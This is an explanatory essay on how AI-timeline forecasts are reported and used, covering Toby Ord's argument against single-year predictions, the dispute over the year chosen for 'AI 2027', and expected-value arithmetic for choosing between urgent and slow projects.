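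Erdil has also named things to watch for. In the November conversation that Patel published, he predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2023 he said that an AI that quickly learned an unfamiliar game would bring his forecast closer to Cotra's. He now expects AI to be good at games, so success at them should move his forecast only a little, while failure should move it later.

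## Which number should guide public statements and plans?

A forecaster who gets one sentence in a news story must choose which part of the distribution to report. The table gives four options for two forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the running example.

| Number | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Running example | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
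| Mode | 2028 | Any year from 2027 to 2031, at 6% each | It will probably have happened by then |
| Median | 2030 | 2054 | It won't happen much earlier |
| Near-term share | 28% by January 2029 | 30% by the end of 2031 | The rest of the probability comes soon afterwards |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | 2028 to 2160 | All the years in between are about equally likely |

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay against giving a single year. An academic who says "four years" may mean the median, but almost everyone will hear "between three and five years", and many will feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by the named year. Ord would rather a policymaker conclude from Kokotajlo's forecast that the AI it describes could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside that range.

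He admits that "no idea when" understates how informative the forecast is. Kokotajlo put 63% of his probability before January 2033, in roughly the first quarter of his interval.

Ranges are also hard to use in conversation. One reader of the essay said friends found even "between 2030 and 2040" hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording roughly fits his own forecast but would be wrong for the running example, which gives only a 38% chance before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. For the running example, those are 2031, 2054 and 2100, which convey the shape of the forecast well. If three dates are too many, the forecaster could say "30% within five years, but a 25% chance that it takes until 2100 or later".

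### Why "AI 2027" takes place in 2027

The dispute over *AI 2027* shows what can go wrong when a forecast becomes known by one year. In 2026, a commenter on Ord's essay asked why *AI 2027* used that year when Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The commenter found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year and would have preferred one from 2028 to 2030. If 2027 passed quietly, the commenter argued, the public would decide that these forecasters were always wrong and miss the point of the scenario.

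A co-author replied that the mode is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about using it. The scenario's year was also Kokotajlo's median when the work began, and the team wanted the scenario to represent his view rather than a compromise. Moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work.

AI Futures Project's dated records support this. They list Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, and as 2028 from February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2038 when the team started the first draft in January 2024, and had moved to 2031 by publication. The commenter therefore had both numbers right. Ord's essay is slightly off, because he says Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027 while the team was writing.

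The team didn't hide the change either. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, acknowledged the later median in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and said they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland gave a similar account in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out that forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold had a similar shape at the time, with peaks around the end of 2027 and medians in 2031.

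Readers who saw only the scenario could easily have missed all this. The front page of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the story the authors' "best guess" and gives their goal as "predictive accuracy". Further down, it describes AI's progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase refers to how fast AI would improve once it was close to automating research, but a reader could think it refers to the year. The original front page mentioned the later medians only in a footnote, and the authors didn't add a note to the introduction until November 2025.

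The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that it didn't report its old medians very prominently. Even a prominent caveat may not reach people who read only headlines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess, but its headline makes it sound as if an expert had postponed a firm date.

The co-author's rule about percentiles is too permissive on its own. In the running example, the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029 is 18%, so the rule would let that forecaster publish a scenario called "AI 2029" even though their median is 2054. Whether the title misleads readers would then depend on how clearly the forecaster explains the choice of year.

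Adding a probability to the title "AI 2027" would have helped more than changing the year. Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance that AI would move at least that quickly. Calling it "a one-in-five scenario" would have made this clear, whereas "AI 2028" would still have given a year without a probability. Kokotajlo later said that, of the titles he had favoured, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

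Another commenter defended the early date differently, arguing that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may come much sooner than they expect, even if it is less than 50% likely to come that soon. This is a good reason to publish an early scenario, but not to let readers think its date is the expected one.

More generally, a detailed story tends to run early because it leaves out surprises. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any single month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. A story built from the most likely next step would leave all of them out. Wars, financial crises and new regulations can delay AI by many years, while a lucky breakthrough can't bring a date only three years away forward by more than three years, so leaving out both kinds of surprise usually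 makes the story faster than the median. One commenter compared this to a project estimated at four months when planned step by step and six once the planner allows for delays.

If a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive in 2027, the scenario's title will look well chosen. But that wouldn't show that a mode was the best number to give the public in 2025, when Lifland and colleagues thought it would probably arrive later.

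### Plans need the probability at their own deadline

Ord split Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by presidential term: 28% for the term then under way, 35% for the one starting in January 2029, 13% for the next and 24% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. It would have given up protection against an early arrival and the benefits of slower work if the arrival was late.

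Early and late arrival also call for different plans. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be much the same as now. By 2035, Ord thinks, a burst bubble could have removed today's leading AI companies, and export controls could have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment might be above 10%, which would change what voters want from AI policy. A plan built around today's officials and companies could therefore work very well if transformative AI arrives in 2028 but be useless if it arrives in 2035.

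Those percentages no longer reflect Kokotajlo's view. By April 2026, he and his colleagues had moved their medians for this milestone to dates about a year and a half earlier. Their November forecast was earlier still.

Ord uses writing a book as an example of how to plan with a broad forecast. After writing *The Precipice*, about the biggest risks to humanity, he thought there wasn't time to write another book. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, print and have a real effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time. If transformative AI would make the book worthless, and the book would otherwise be unaffected, it keeps about 80% of its expected value.

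With the running example's 30% chance, the same book keeps 70% of its expected value. To beat a project that delivers its value immediately, the book would have to be 1.25 times as valuable on Ord's forecast and 1.43 times as valuable on the running example's. Those requirements are modest, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. If the book would keep a quarter of its value even after transformative AI arrived, the expected loss in the running example would fall from 30% to 22.5%.

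The median can't replace this calculation. As shown earlier, a median of 2050 is compatible with either a 5% or a 35% chance of transformative AI in the next five years, so the same book could keep either 95% or 65% of its value.

The near-term share isn't enough for planning longer projects either. Interpolating between Ord's published probabilities gives about a 43% chance of transformative AI within ten years, so a ten-year project keeps about 57% of its value. In the running example, it keeps 65%. Compared with Ord's forecast, the running example is worse for the five-year book but better for the ten-year project, because its yearly chance of transformative AI falls sharply after 2031. Planning any project requires the cumulative probability of transformative AI by the date that project pays off.

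### Should early arrival get extra weight?

One commenter on Ord's essay agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter had three main reasons:

- Early arrival is riskier, and work probably makes more difference where the danger is greater. It is also easier to design useful work for a world that closely resembles today's.
- Early arrival is quite likely. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five.
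- Work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes early.

Ord accepts part of this. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival and give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. He also agrees that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. Sometimes that added value matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late.

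His disagreement is mostly about people who already work on the AI transition. He thinks they hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after considering timelines.

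How large the extra weight must be depends on the probabilities. Suppose a five-year project is worth 1 if transformative AI takes longer than five years and nothing if it doesn't. An urgent project is worth w if transformative AI comes within five years, and s if it takes longer. With a near-term share of p, the urgent project has the higher expected value when

p × w + (1 − p) × s > 1 − p

The table shows how large w has to be.

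| Chance within five years | If urgent work is useless later (s = 0) | If it is half as useful later (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in Ord's forecast | more than 4 | more than 2 |
| 30%, as in the running example | more than 2.3 | more than 1.2 |
| 50%, as in the commenter's forecast | more than 1 | more than 0.5 |

For someone with Ord's probability, urgent work is the better choice only if its effect in its best case is two to four times the slow project's effect in its own best case. At 50%, urgent work can be the better choice even if its best-case effect is no larger than the slow project's. The commenter was forecasting automated research rather than Ord's transformative AI, so the first and last rows don't measure a disagreement about a single event. But they show how two people could accept the same reasoning and choose different careers.

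The value of s can also be disputed. A second commenter doubted that work aimed at early arrival does little harm if AI takes longer, because companies such as Anthropic use the belief that powerful AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves. If such work speeds up a dangerous race, s could be negative, and w would have to be larger than in the table. Writing safety tests for current models doesn't carry the same risk, so using a single value of s for all urgent work would be misleading.

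Ord supports his case for slow projects with examples from his own experience. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years before Ord's essay, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but Ord chose them because they succeeded. Someone deciding whether to found an organisation today should also count the slow and urgent projects that failed.

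Even if the field should put most of its effort into preparing for early arrival, one more person may do more good on a slow project when hundreds of others already work on the urgent ones. The commenter's advice was for most people, or at least most of the skilled labour, so it leaves room for some slow projects. Ord also wants a mixed portfolio. To decide how many people should move, they would need better forecasts and a count of how many people already work on each kind of project.
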